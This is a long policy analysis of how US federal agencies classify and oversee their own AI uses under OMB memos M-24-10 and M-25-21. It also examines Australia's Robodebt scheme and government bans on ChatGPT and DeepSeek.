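Most of the safeguards in M-24-10 remain in M-25-21. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) finds impact assessments, testing, independent review, monitoring, training, human oversight and waivers in both memos. Under M-24-10 the Chief AI Officer or an advisory board did the independent review, but M-25-21 lets anyone in the agency do it if they had no part in developing the system. OMB also added the exemption for pilots and a required signature from the person who accepts the risk.

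M-25-21 made its largest cuts to protections for the public. M-24-10 required agencies to announce their use of such systems in plain language, look for and reduce discrimination, notify people affected by a rights-impacting system, and let them opt out where practicable. Under M-25-21, agencies are to document effects on civil rights and offer an appeal. Under the older rules, the claimant in the benefits office would have learned about the chatbot and could perhaps have asked for a human instead.

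### A résumé-screening tool goes through the procedure

Suppose the labor department's personnel office wants an AI tool that reads résumés and reports which applicants meet a job's minimum qualifications. Pre-employment screening is on OMB's list, so the office must treat the tool as high-impact unless it can show that the output is not a principal basis for rejecting anyone.

OPM's guidance from August 2026 explains how to decide. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, calls the question "functional, not formal" and asks what actually supplies the justification for the decision. In the view of Kupor, OPM's director, résumé screening is usually not high-impact if

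- the tool finds and summarizes the relevant passages and refers back to the documents;
- an official reviews the whole application, not just the summary;
- the official would reach the same result from the documents alone, and justifies the decision by citing them.

If officials in practice approve whatever the tool produces, the use is high-impact regardless of the written procedure. Agencies still make their own determinations, and OPM's views are not OMB's. If the personnel office meets the conditions, an official records the determination, notifies the Chief AI Officer, and lists the tool in the inventory as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. The seven safeguards then don't apply, though other hiring law still does.

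Kupor's test is sensible, but it is hard to meet while still saving the time that the tool was bought to save. Suppose 600 people apply, and an official needs ten minutes to read an application in full and one minute to read the tool's summary. Relying on the summaries cuts the reading from 100 hours to ten, but it makes the tool high-impact. Reading every application in full keeps the exemption but saves little time. The most likely compromise is to read in full only the applications that the tool recommends, which leaves the rejected applicants without the independent review that justified the exemption.

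Staff cuts make an agency's judgment of its own AI uses less reliable. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) attributes the view in its title to an information technology official at the Department of Agriculture. If an agency's determination relies on careful human review and the reviewers then leave, the determination becomes wrong even though its text hasn't changed.

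OPM wrote its guidance because it thought agencies were making the opposite mistake. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Starr, OPM's chief information officer, says agencies were treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Starr blames incentives: an HR employee who tries a new tool risks an accusation of misuse, while the benefits of faster hiring go to somebody else. The average federal hire takes 87 days. Carpenter's work on drug approval would predict this kind of wrongful refusal, but Starr doesn't say how many tools agencies turned down. Kupor also reminds agencies that the high-impact label does not forbid a tool. An agency that applies the label too cautiously but still uses the tool takes on the work of seven safeguards.

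FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the clearer instructions. But Anex-Ries worried that a tool could summarize and recommend candidates, and strongly affect who gets the job, without being subject to the safeguards.

An agency can correctly classify an AI tool as high-impact and still use it before finishing the risk checks. In January 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using OpenAI's GPT-4 to score applicants' résumés. ICE classified the tool as high-impact, but FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that ICE was still working on the pre-deployment test, impact assessment and independent review while already using the tool. NBC News had just reported that an error in an AI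 screening tool had sent ICE recruits to offices without training, though it is unclear whether this was the same tool. ICE had retired the résumé-scoring tool by July.

### Why 2025's growth is both 70% and 105%

Agencies report their AI uses to OMB once a year and publish what they can. The combined inventory had 710 entries in 2023, 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* counts 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory (12% of all entries), including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. In 2024, about 16% of entries were rights- or safety-impacting, so the number of uses in the top category rose while their share fell.

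News reports disagree about how much disclosed AI use grew in 2025 because they start from different totals for 2024. The final 2024 file has 2,133 entries, which makes the increase 69%. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* rounds this up. Government Executive gets 105% because it starts from an earlier, incomplete count of 1,757, so 69% is the better figure.

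Even 69% overstates the growth in actual use. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the increase came from including research projects, not from a change in the agency's use of AI. Without NASA, the increase is 51%. About 9% of the 2025 entries describe uses that agencies have already retired, and many others are pilots or plans.

Other rules also lower the count. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not report. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies report 20 common uses of commercial AI collectively, including drafting documents, summarizing reports and searching for agency information. The press office's chatbot would then have no entry of its own. The benefits office would have to report its chatbot separately if it judged the use high-impact, but an office that described the same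 work as "searching for agency information" might never write an entry about it. In the 2025 list, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot without saying what data it handled or who checked its output.

### The same uses a year later

Checking whether agencies judge consistently requires following individual uses from one year to the next, which totals don't allow. The 2024 file had no identification numbers, so Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, matched entries across years themselves. They first linked entries from the same agency whose titles were identical or nearly so. For the rest, a program scored possible pairs, giving 72% of the weight to the title, 20% to the description and 8% to the bureau, and proposed the best matches. One of the researchers checked 186 of these and accepted 170.

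The matching linked 1,332 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories, or 62% of the 2024 entries. Nearly nine in ten of the links came from the simple title rules, so errors in the scoring can't have affected many of them. The 801 unmatched entries from 2024 are a bigger limitation. Some of those uses had ended, but agencies may have renamed, merged or split others beyond recognition, and their classifications could follow a different pattern from those of the matched uses.

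| Classification in 2024 | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed high-impact, determined not | Not high-impact | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights- or safety-impacting (272) | 228 | 16 | 28 | 0 |
| Neither (1,045) | 13 | 44 | 902 | 86 |
| Blank or other (15) | 8 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

Of the 272 uses in the top category in 2024, 44 (16%) left it. A downgrade is not necessarily an error, since the 2024 label may have been too cautious or the agency may have started to use the system for something less serious. The definition also changed somewhat. Each explanation would reflect differently on the agency's judgment, but agencies gave no explanation for most of the 44. Of the 28 uses that moved straight to "not high-impact", 18 came with no reason, including all of those at Veterans Affairs.

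OMB's reporting rules allow this. An agency must give a written reason when it labels a use as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. It does not have to justify labeling a use simply "not high-impact", even if it called the same use rights-impacting a year before. The table also shows some movement in the other direction. Of the uses that had been in neither category, agencies moved 44 into the category that requires a written reason and 13 into the high-impact category.

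The reasons agencies did give were often thin. Das and colleagues read all 109 justifications in the 2025 inventory and found only 69 different texts. All 32 from the Justice Department were the same sentence, which restates OMB's definition with "not" added. One of the 32 concerns LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial records search. Justice described the tool's outputs in the same words in 2024 and 2025, but moved it out of the rights-impacting category. The department left the impact assessment question blank in 2024 and no longer had to answer it in 2025.

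Kupor says an agency can overcome the presumption only with "a documented factual basis", but Justice's standard sentence contains no facts and is general enough to fit either a word processor or a system for predicting crime. Standard wording is partly defensible, because OMB encourages agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks, and 32 similar search tools might deserve the same answer. The inventory also contains only a summary, so fuller reasons may be in the Chief AI Officer's files. In several entries, the Department of Energy gave the even odder reason that nobody had yet determined the impact.

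### Different contexts and different judgments

Agencies are supposed to reach different answers when their uses differ, just as the press office and the benefits office should judge the same chatbot differently. Asking which fact about the use would explain a difference helps to tell whether it is justified or inconsistent.

Sometimes an agency has a plausible explanation for reporting few high-impact uses. NASA reported only one among its 425 entries, and said that most of its AI is still in research, partly because its safety standards for human spaceflight are so strict. This explanation rests on facts about NASA's work that an outsider could check.

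The Justice Department's classification of PATTERN, a tool that scores how likely federal prisoners are to reoffend, is harder to explain. The department listed the tool twice in 2024 and called it rights-impacting both times. In 2025 the Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact and the Bureau of Prisons did not, although both entries gave recidivism risk scores as the output. Judged by context, the Bureau's use ought to be the riskier one, because the Bureau holds the prisoners being scored, while the Office of Justice Programs mainly makes grants and supports research. Predictions of reoffending are also on OMB's list, so the Bureau needed a good reason for its answer.

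Veterans Affairs did something similar with two lines of ultrasound machines. In 2024 it labeled both lines rights- and safety-impacting. In 2025 it described the same output for both but classified only one as high-impact, and it gave no reason in either entry.

Other cases depend on what "principal basis" means. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) rebutted the presumption for 46 active uses in its January 2026 inventory, almost as many as the 51 it classified as high-impact. One was ELITE, a Palantir software tool that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS reasoned that the tool's outputs were "limited to normalized address data" (addresses in a standard format) and so were not a principal basis for any significant decision. Unlike Justice's sentence, this explanation describes the tool. Although an address does not determine whether someone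 can be deported, it may well determine which home officers visit, and a wrong one could send them to a stranger's.

Das and colleagues raise the same problem with systems that rank or flag cases for staff. Agencies classified only about half of these systems as high-impact, because a human still makes the final decision in the rest. But before any human looks at a case, the ranking determines whether it gets a quick answer or close scrutiny.

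Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether an output is a principal basis. Friedler suggests asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That question would be easier to answer and harder to evade, but it would also cover every search tool a caseworker consults and give Starr's cautious HR offices more reason to hold back. The broader test makes sense if the safeguards are easy enough to apply to minor uses. If all seven are required, OMB would probably do better to keep the narrower test and require a factual reason whenever an agency says that a listed use doesn't meet it.

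Agencies also differ in how they reach their judgments, and their work does not explain this. Langevin separates differences in risk, which call for flexibility, from differences in procedure, which mostly reflect staffing and budgets. GSA has an AI safety team that reviews potential high-impact uses. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small agency that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., was still developing its procedure when it published its compliance plan, even though a risk score for someone on parole needs at least as much scrutiny as most of what GSA runs.

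### Blank answers and missing assessments

A blank field in the inventory may mean that nobody assessed the system, or that somebody did but nobody recorded it. Only a missing assessment directly puts claimants or patients at risk, but outsiders can't tell from the blank field which of the two happened.

In the 2025 inventory, 102 deployed high-impact entries, or 45% of the total, had no answer to the question about potential impacts. Veterans Affairs, which uses AI to help review breast exams and colonoscopies, accounted for 94 of them. The department uploaded a new version in April 2026. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the department had completed the risk management answers for 90 deployed high-impact uses and had retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. These appear to be the same 94 entries, so most of the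 blanks were failures of reporting by then. Neither version shows whether the department had done the assessments long before or rushed them as the deadline approached.

Information can also disappear from the record while the system stays the same. In 2024, Veterans Affairs described in detail the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score and listed race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status among the model's features. A year later it left the questions about data, personal information and demographic features blank, though nothing in the new entry suggests that the model had changed.

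Some answers seem to have changed because agencies read the question differently. For 52 uses that appear in both years, the Department of the Interior said in 2024 that the AI had an authority to operate (ATO), a security approval, and in 2025 that it did not. Interior probably did not withdraw these approvals. An ATO often covers a larger system that contains the AI, so an official could honestly answer either way.

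Agencies' AI records have long been poor. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the inventories of 20 agencies, covering about 1,200 uses, and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Some left out whether a system was in use or only planned, and two included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University found in 2023 that about half of federal agencies had not published a required inventory. According to Langevin, the three could verify fewer than 40% of the actions that the main federal AI directives had ordered. Stanford HAI's *Federal AI Leadership and Compliance* (2025) described implementation of the earlier directives as weak and inconsistent, and examined what agencies had since done under M-24-10. It found that nearly half of the agencies' plans did not explain how the agencies would make their inventories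 complete.

These findings span the Trump and Biden administrations and several sets of rules, so the wording of M-25-21 can't be the main cause. They also concern reporting, so an agency with a bad inventory might still test its systems well. But it is hard to see how its Chief AI Officer could oversee uses the office has never listed.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) failed both to list all its AI uses and to set up a process for identifying high-impact ones. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that it published no inventory from 2021 to 2024. Its first, in March 2026, had seven entries and no high-impact uses. SBA had signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir for fraud prevention that January. In September, its inspector general found that the inventory omitted a pilot that used AI to flag possible fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said the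 pilot was not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the inspector general disagreed, and also found that SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had never convened its AI governance board.

The inspector general has the stronger case, because detecting fraud against government services is on OMB's list, and a borrower whose loan the model flags may face an investigation. The managers could have argued that investigators would examine each loan themselves. They could also have run the project as a certified pilot, which would have exempted it from the safeguards but not from the inventory. The case is unusual because someone independent judged the use a second time. SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

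### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put safeguards in place for their high-impact AI uses or stop those uses. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by then. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any use that did not comply, and listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from records. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed the independent review was not finished. The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had posted no update when FedScoop published its article.

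Several agencies met the deadline partly by reclassifying AI uses as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for two deployed uses of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. These changes may well be corrections. An assistant that drafts emails does not obviously threaten anyone's rights, and an official may have chosen the first label out of caution. But the timing is also consistent with agencies wanting to avoid the work required for high-impact uses.

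DHS posted its update in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had filled in most of the safeguards for its high-impact uses. It had also raised one airport screening tool to high-impact. Other changes are harder to defend:

- Customs and Border Protection decided that a mobile identity tool for travelers was not high-impact after all, gave no reason, and erased the answers about safeguards that it had already supplied.
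- ICE relabelled a license plate reader as a pilot, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard answers, which had all read "in-progress".
- ICE disclosed that a translation tool used in immigration interviews had been running since June 2025. The previous inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

The license plate reader is the most important case for the design of the rules. OMB exempts pilots so that agencies can try a system on a small scale before they commit to it. ICE reclassified the reader as a pilot after it had already operated for months. This reverses that order unless ICE also cut back the reader's use, and ICE did not say that it had.

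ICE also retired its Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated how likely immigrants awaiting a decision outside detention were to abscond. ICE gave no reason, so the retirement isn't evidence that the rules worked as OMB intended, by ending uses that could not meet the safeguards.

Hardly any agency has reported a waiver. The one that FedScoop describes is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Chief AI Officer waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The laboratory had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it didn't need a waiver. The shortage of waivers doesn't show that agencies are meeting the requirements. An agency that can relabel a use as not high-impact, with a one-sentence explanation or none, has little reason to seek a waiver, which requires it to write a risk assessment, report to OMB and renew the decision every year.

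Das and colleagues recommend removing that advantage. Whenever an agency moves a use into or out of the top category, they want it to state the old and new labels, the office responsible, the evidence, and whether the system, the criteria or only the record had changed. They also want permanent identification numbers, and public files that distinguish late answers from those the agency no longer has to give. These changes would make a relabelling about as visible as a waiver without requiring OMB to take over the judgment.

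### How OMB could measure agencies' errors

Agency judgment works better than a blanket decision only while agencies' error rate stays below the break-even rate. That error rate can't be calculated from the inventories, because almost no use is classified twice. OMB could estimate it with fairly little effort. It already has the right to ask for agencies' determinations, and it could draw 100 uses at random, remove the labels, and have two trained officials from different agencies classify each one from the full file.

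If each official misclassifies a share e of the uses, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on a share 2e(1 − e). Disagreement on 18 of the 100 uses would imply that each misclassifies about 10%, and disagreement on 28 would imply about 17%. OMB could then see whether a fixed set of questions, like the one Canada gives its departments, lowered the error rate.

The estimate would cover only the labels, not the quality of testing. ICE labeled its résumé screener correctly but tested it badly. The estimate would also be too low if officials shared a misconception. For example, two officials who both believed that a human signature always takes a system out of the high-impact category would mislabel the same systems and still agree.

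## Robodebt: an agency that misjudged its own system

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used a fixed formula to decide that people who had received welfare benefits owed it money. The scheme, known as Robodebt, was simple automation, not machine learning, but it is still good evidence about who should judge risk, because the same department designed the system, ran it and decided that it was lawful. A public inquiry obtained more than 958,000 government documents about the scheme, so outsiders can see how the department came to misjudge it, which is seldom possible with American agencies.

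### How averaging created false debts

Australian law bases most benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight. Human Services compared the earnings recipients reported with the tax office's record of what their employers had paid them. If the figures differed, it asked the recipient to explain. If the recipient did not reply or could not explain the difference, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period and treated the result as actual earnings.

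Suppose a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, loses the job, and receives a benefit from January to June. Under this example's invented rules, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for each dollar the recipient earns above A$150 a fortnight.

| | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight, July to December | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
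| Income per fortnight, January to June | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight, January to June | A$500 | A$75 |
| Benefit due over those 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$975 |
| Debt, if the person received A$6,500 | A$0 | A$5,525 |

The person owes nothing, but with the 10% penalty that Human Services could add, the demand comes to about A$6,078. In general, someone who earned Y in the year and nothing during k fortnights on benefit gets a false debt of

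k × t × (Y/26 − f)

where f is the amount a recipient can earn freely and t is the share of each further dollar that they lose. The debt can't exceed the benefit paid. It grows with Y, so the formula did most harm to people who had earned well before they needed help.

If the employer had reported that the job ended in December, the system would have spread the income over the right 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers could give the whole financial year as the period of employment. Students were also at risk because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, according to a report written for the inquiry and described on Austaxpolicy.

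Before Robodebt, Human Services had seldom used income averaging, and then usually when the recipient agreed that it matched their real income. Staff had reviewed about 20,000 suspicious files a year and asked employers for details where necessary. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, about 14 times as many per year, with as little staff involvement as possible. Recipients had to document earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department had told them on its website to keep payslips for six months. These details come from the inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

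### The legal warning that Cabinet never saw

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes, traced the idea for the scheme to compliance staff at Human Services. In June 2014 they wrote that the law already allowed averaging, but they had misread a provision that permits it only in particular circumstances. In the department's own analysis that year, just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff had calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure doesn't measure the size of the errors, but it should have stopped anyone from treating an averaged debt as proven.

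A separate department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare law and policy. In November 2014 its lawyers advised that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". LSJ, a legal journal, reports that there is no evidence Human Services received this advice at the time. But in January 2015 Social Services sent Human Services its objections in writing. Mark Withnell, who managed compliance at Human Services, then removed the references to averaging and new legislation from a draft brief for ministers.

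The final brief said that Social Services thought the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, the minister for Social Services, signed it on February 20 and told the departments to work on the necessary changes. By March 3, Human Services had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that did not mention averaging, said no legislation was needed, and claimed the department would assess income as before. Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved it on March 25. The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

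Two inquiries disagree about whether Morrison should have noticed the change. The Royal Commission found that Morrison knew the plan still relied on averaging, had read the legal warning a few weeks earlier, and should have asked why it had disappeared. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) took a more lenient view, noting that Robodebt was one of 51 proposals from the portfolio, that ministers worked mainly from the finance department's summaries, and that the head of Social Services had vouched for the proposal.

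The two commissions disagree partly about what Social Services would have answered if Morrison had asked. The Royal Commission thought the department's deputy secretary, Serena Wilson, would have said that Human Services had dropped averaging, which Morrison would have known was wrong. The anti-corruption commission thought the department would have said it now understood how the plan complied with the law, and that a minister could reasonably have accepted this. If the anti-corruption commission is right, Morrison is less to blame, but the Cabinet process was less reliable, because even a minister who asked the right question would probably have received a false assurance.

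### Checks that failed after approval

Human Services tried the process on 2,600 people in May and June 2015, and about 60% did not respond. The system would therefore average the income of far more people than the department had assumed. Staff drafted a brief on the results for the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, but it was never sent to her. The manual version started on July 1 anyway. In early 2016 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, warned managers that staff could not investigate discrepancies properly, and a year later she wrote to Campbell directly. The Royal Commission found that Campbell did not engage with the concerns.

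By January 2017 the press was reporting many complaints about Robodebt. Human Services still had no legal advice on the scheme's use of averaging, so its acting head asked for some. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had this work stopped for fear that the Ombudsman would learn the scheme was unlawful.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had just begun an inquiry. Wilson met the Ombudsman's staff on January 16 and did not mention the 2014 advice. Social Services then obtained new advice supporting averaging. The Royal Commission found that this new advice was wrong and had been written under pressure. The Ombudsman eventually received both pieces of advice, with a false explanation that the earlier one concerned a different proposal. In April the Ombudsman reported that the scheme was consistent with the law.

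Deception only partly explains that result. The Canberra Times reported that the Ombudsman's staff were unconvinced by the new advice, and the Royal Commission found that the office could have commissioned outside legal advice but did not. An investigator who relies on a department's lawyers to decide whether the department broke the law adds very little to the department's own judgment.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where recipients could challenge their debts, found the fault and rejected averaging in many cases, but Human Services kept using it on everyone else. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful. The government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone that November. The Royal Commission later recommended publishing the tribunal's important first-instance rulings on social security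 and bringing them to senior officials' attention.

### What the scheme cost

The Commonwealth unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures come from the Federal Court judge Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The claims therefore averaged about A$4,100 per person. The government later cancelled the debts and refunded what it had collected. Beach also refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts.

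A first class action settlement, in 2021, was worth about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then published documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen, and two claimants sought to reopen the case. On June 23, 2026, Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million on top of the first. It provides

- A$475 million in compensation, of which A$35 million goes to the company that funded the litigation;
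- up to A$60 million to administer the payments;
- up to A$13.5 million in legal costs.

Claimants can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, depending on their category, or ask for an individual assessment. The last payments are due by the end of July 2028. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered and puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is more than the savings expected from the whole package.

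### Local judgment and central pressure

Human Services had the local knowledge that is normally a reason to let agencies judge their own systems. It knew that debts based on averaged income were usually inaccurate, that most people in the trial had not replied, and that some of its staff objected. Its officials failed to act on this knowledge, and some of them hid it.

The anti-corruption commission lists four main causes of Withnell's conduct. Two arose in the compliance branch, which had a "profound ignorance" of social security law and failed to involve the department's own lawyers properly. The other two were an unrealistic timetable and pressure from a deputy secretary, Malisa Golightly, to meet it. Some of that pressure began higher up. Morrison had publicly promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the Royal Commission found that the drive for savings affected managers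 at every level. But the department chose the unlawful method of delivering those savings, and the anti-corruption commission accepted evidence that Morrison never asked officials to avoid new legislation.

Cabinet's approval provided almost none of the benefit of a second review, because ministers depended on the department's description of its own plan. It also made the scheme harder to stop. Alan Tudge, who became minister for Human Services in 2016, believed Cabinet's decision was binding, and the budget already included the A$1.7 billion in savings. An agency that approves its own system can at least withdraw the approval without asking the whole government to give up budgeted savings.

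Whether the law allowed averaging was a question well suited to a central decision, because the answer did not depend on any recipient's circumstances and one competent answer would have settled it for all of them. The anti-corruption commission thinks that independent legal advice in 2015 would very likely have prevented the scheme from being approved without new legislation. But a central lawyer could not have predicted how many people would ignore the letters, and the department had to run a trial to find that out. Robodebt is therefore stronger evidence for outside review of legality than for central approval of whole systems. It is also a single case, famous because it went so badly, so it can't show how often agencies misjudge their systems.

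### Who answered for it

In September 2024 a public service inquiry found that 12 officials had breached the code of conduct. It named only Campbell and Renée Leon, her successor as head of Human Services, SBS reported. The inquiry also described senior leaders who intimidated staff and avoided blame by pointing to work they had delegated, according to The New Daily (2024). These leaders benefited from Thompson's problem of many hands and made it worse.

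The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which announced in June 2024 that it would not investigate. Its main reason was that an investigation would not add value in the public interest (Robertson, 2025, *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission*). According to Shepparton News, the decision was reversed after the inspector found that the anti-corruption commission's head, Paul Brereton, had ties to one of the six and had not properly withdrawn from the matter.

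The new investigation, which ended in March 2026, found that Withnell had corruptly misled Social Services in 2015 and that Wilson had corruptly misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, of corruption. Morrison welcomed the result as a rejection of the Royal Commission's findings. Withnell and Wilson had retired. Neither will be prosecuted as a result of the investigation, because their key admissions cannot be used in a criminal court and the remaining evidence is too weak.

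The class action included a claim that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or recklessly ignored the possibility. Beach thought this claim was especially strong for the period after 2017. The case settled before a court could decide the claim, and taxpayers will pay the compensation.

### Australia's current rules

Other bodies now have a better chance of checking some of the judgments that Human Services got wrong. In February 2026 the government told the anti-corruption commission that it had carried out the Royal Commission's main recommendations on budget proposals and the Ombudsman. Departments must state in a budget proposal whether it needs a change in the law, attach any legal advice on that question, and state whether the Australian Government Solicitor agrees with the advice. Had these rules applied at the time, Cabinet should have received the 2014 advice. But the recommendations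 do not require a department to seek legal advice, so a proposal could still reach Cabinet without any. Departments must also use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman, but none of the recommendations requires the Ombudsman to get independent legal advice when a department's advice looks doubtful.

Agencies still make most of the decisions about their own use of AI. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's Policy for the Responsible Use of AI in Government, in the version that took effect in December 2025, each agency keeps a register of its AI uses and makes a named person accountable for each one. The agency also decides which uses meet the policy's criteria for an impact assessment, carries out the assessment and rates the risk. Agencies report high-risk uses to the Digital Transformation Agency, and the government's 2025 plan for AI in the public service provides for a central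 committee to review them. As with the American high-impact label, outside scrutiny depends on how the agency classifies its own system.

Robodebt itself might fall outside these rules. The policy uses an international definition under which an AI system infers from its input how to produce an output, and dividing a year's income by 26 involves no inference. The Royal Commission's recommendations on automation were broader. It asked the government to consider both a single legal framework for all automated decisions, with published algorithms and a clear route to review, and a body with the power to audit such systems for fairness and bias. In March 2026 the independent member of parliament Chaney (2026) was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*.

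## Product bans: from ChatGPT to DeepSeek

Robodebt went on harming people because nobody with the power to stop it acted in time. A ban can end the use of a dangerous product everywhere within days, but it also stops harmless uses that nobody has examined. When ChatGPT appeared, each American agency decided for itself whether to block it. Two years later, some governments banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from all their departments at once.

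### Blocks on ChatGPT in 2023

In a March 2023 memo, the Department of Agriculture rated the risk of ChatGPT "HIGH" for three reasons (USDA, 2023). Malicious users could get around OpenAI's safeguards to write phishing emails or malware. Employees might type in personal data, proprietary government data or regulated information about food and farming. The answers might be wrong, and the federal government did not validate them. The memo recommended blocking ChatGPT on all the department's networks and replacing it with "secure approved products".

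Only the second reason, the risk of exposing data, gives much support to a block. An employee who pasted a file into the public chatbot gave it to an outside company, and the department could not get it back. Criminals can write phishing emails with ChatGPT whether or not the department's employees use it, and how much wrong answers matter depends on the job. OpenAI also disputed the relevance of a vulnerability that the department had cited, according to *How risky is ChatGPT?*, FedScoop's survey of agencies' policies.

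Other agencies gave similar reasons. Federal News Network reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) blocked ChatGPT and similar sites in early May, calling this an "interim decision". GSA followed in June, also concerned that developers might have trained the models on material they had no right to use. The Social Security Administration wanted to protect personal and health information, according to FedScoop's *Social Security Administration issues temporary block on generative AI*. It had not yet used generative AI, so its block interrupted no official work.

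Most of these agencies allowed exceptions. EPA employees with a "compelling" use could apply to an information security officer. GSA let staff use public chatbots for research and for questions that involved only public data. The Department of Energy made exceptions for business and mission needs and set up a secure testing environment, according to FedScoop's *More federal agencies join in temporarily blocking or banning ChatGPT*. In October, the Department of Agriculture created a review board for proposed uses and a separate route for researchers. Under USDA's (2023) interim guidance, a research approval did not cover later use of the tool for other work, so the department was judging uses as well as the product.

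DHS, by contrast, conditionally approved ChatGPT and three other tools for use with public information, and required employees to get approval and attend training. DHS also holds a lot of sensitive data, so data sensitivity alone can't explain why some agencies blocked ChatGPT and others didn't. Agencies may also have differed in how much they trusted employees to follow rules about what not to enter.

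Agencies were also under pressure to copy one another. On May 18, Senator John Barrasso cited EPA's block in letters asking the secretaries of Energy and the Interior to do the same, according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Barrasso Tells Agencies to Block AI Access* (2023). Energy later blocked ChatGPT, while Interior told staff not to enter non-public data into unauthorized systems. The letters may have had no effect on either decision, but they show how one agency's precaution can become a standard that others must justify departing from. Hood describes this as herding.

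### The instruction against general bans

In October 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which discouraged agencies from imposing general bans on generative AI. It advised them to limit access to particular services when specific risk assessments called for it, and to write guidelines for appropriate use. The order did not prohibit bans, and the blocks at Energy, Veterans Affairs and Social Security were still in place in early 2024.

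President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A second order that month, published in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The instruction against general bans therefore no longer applies. Current policy comes from OMB's M-25-21, which directs agencies to prioritize innovation and remove bureaucratic barriers, according to AGORA's summary, *Memo 25-21* (2025). A general block on chatbots would fit badly with those aims, but each agency writes its own generative AI policy, which was due by December 2025.

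The Department of Agriculture missed the deadline, according to FedManager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*. GovExec's *USDA is using AI, but doesn't have the required controls* (May 2026) reported that the department had no generative AI policy, although it was using AI to estimate crop yields and make recommendations on permits. The department's inspector general found in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) that it had not fully put the required security and governance controls in place. A temporary block gives an agency time to prepare its own judgment, but Agriculture had still not finished preparing three years after its block.

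### DeepSeek in American agencies and states

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. People could use it through a free app or website, and anyone could download its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run the model on their own computers. Under its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores users' requests and uploaded files in China, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026).

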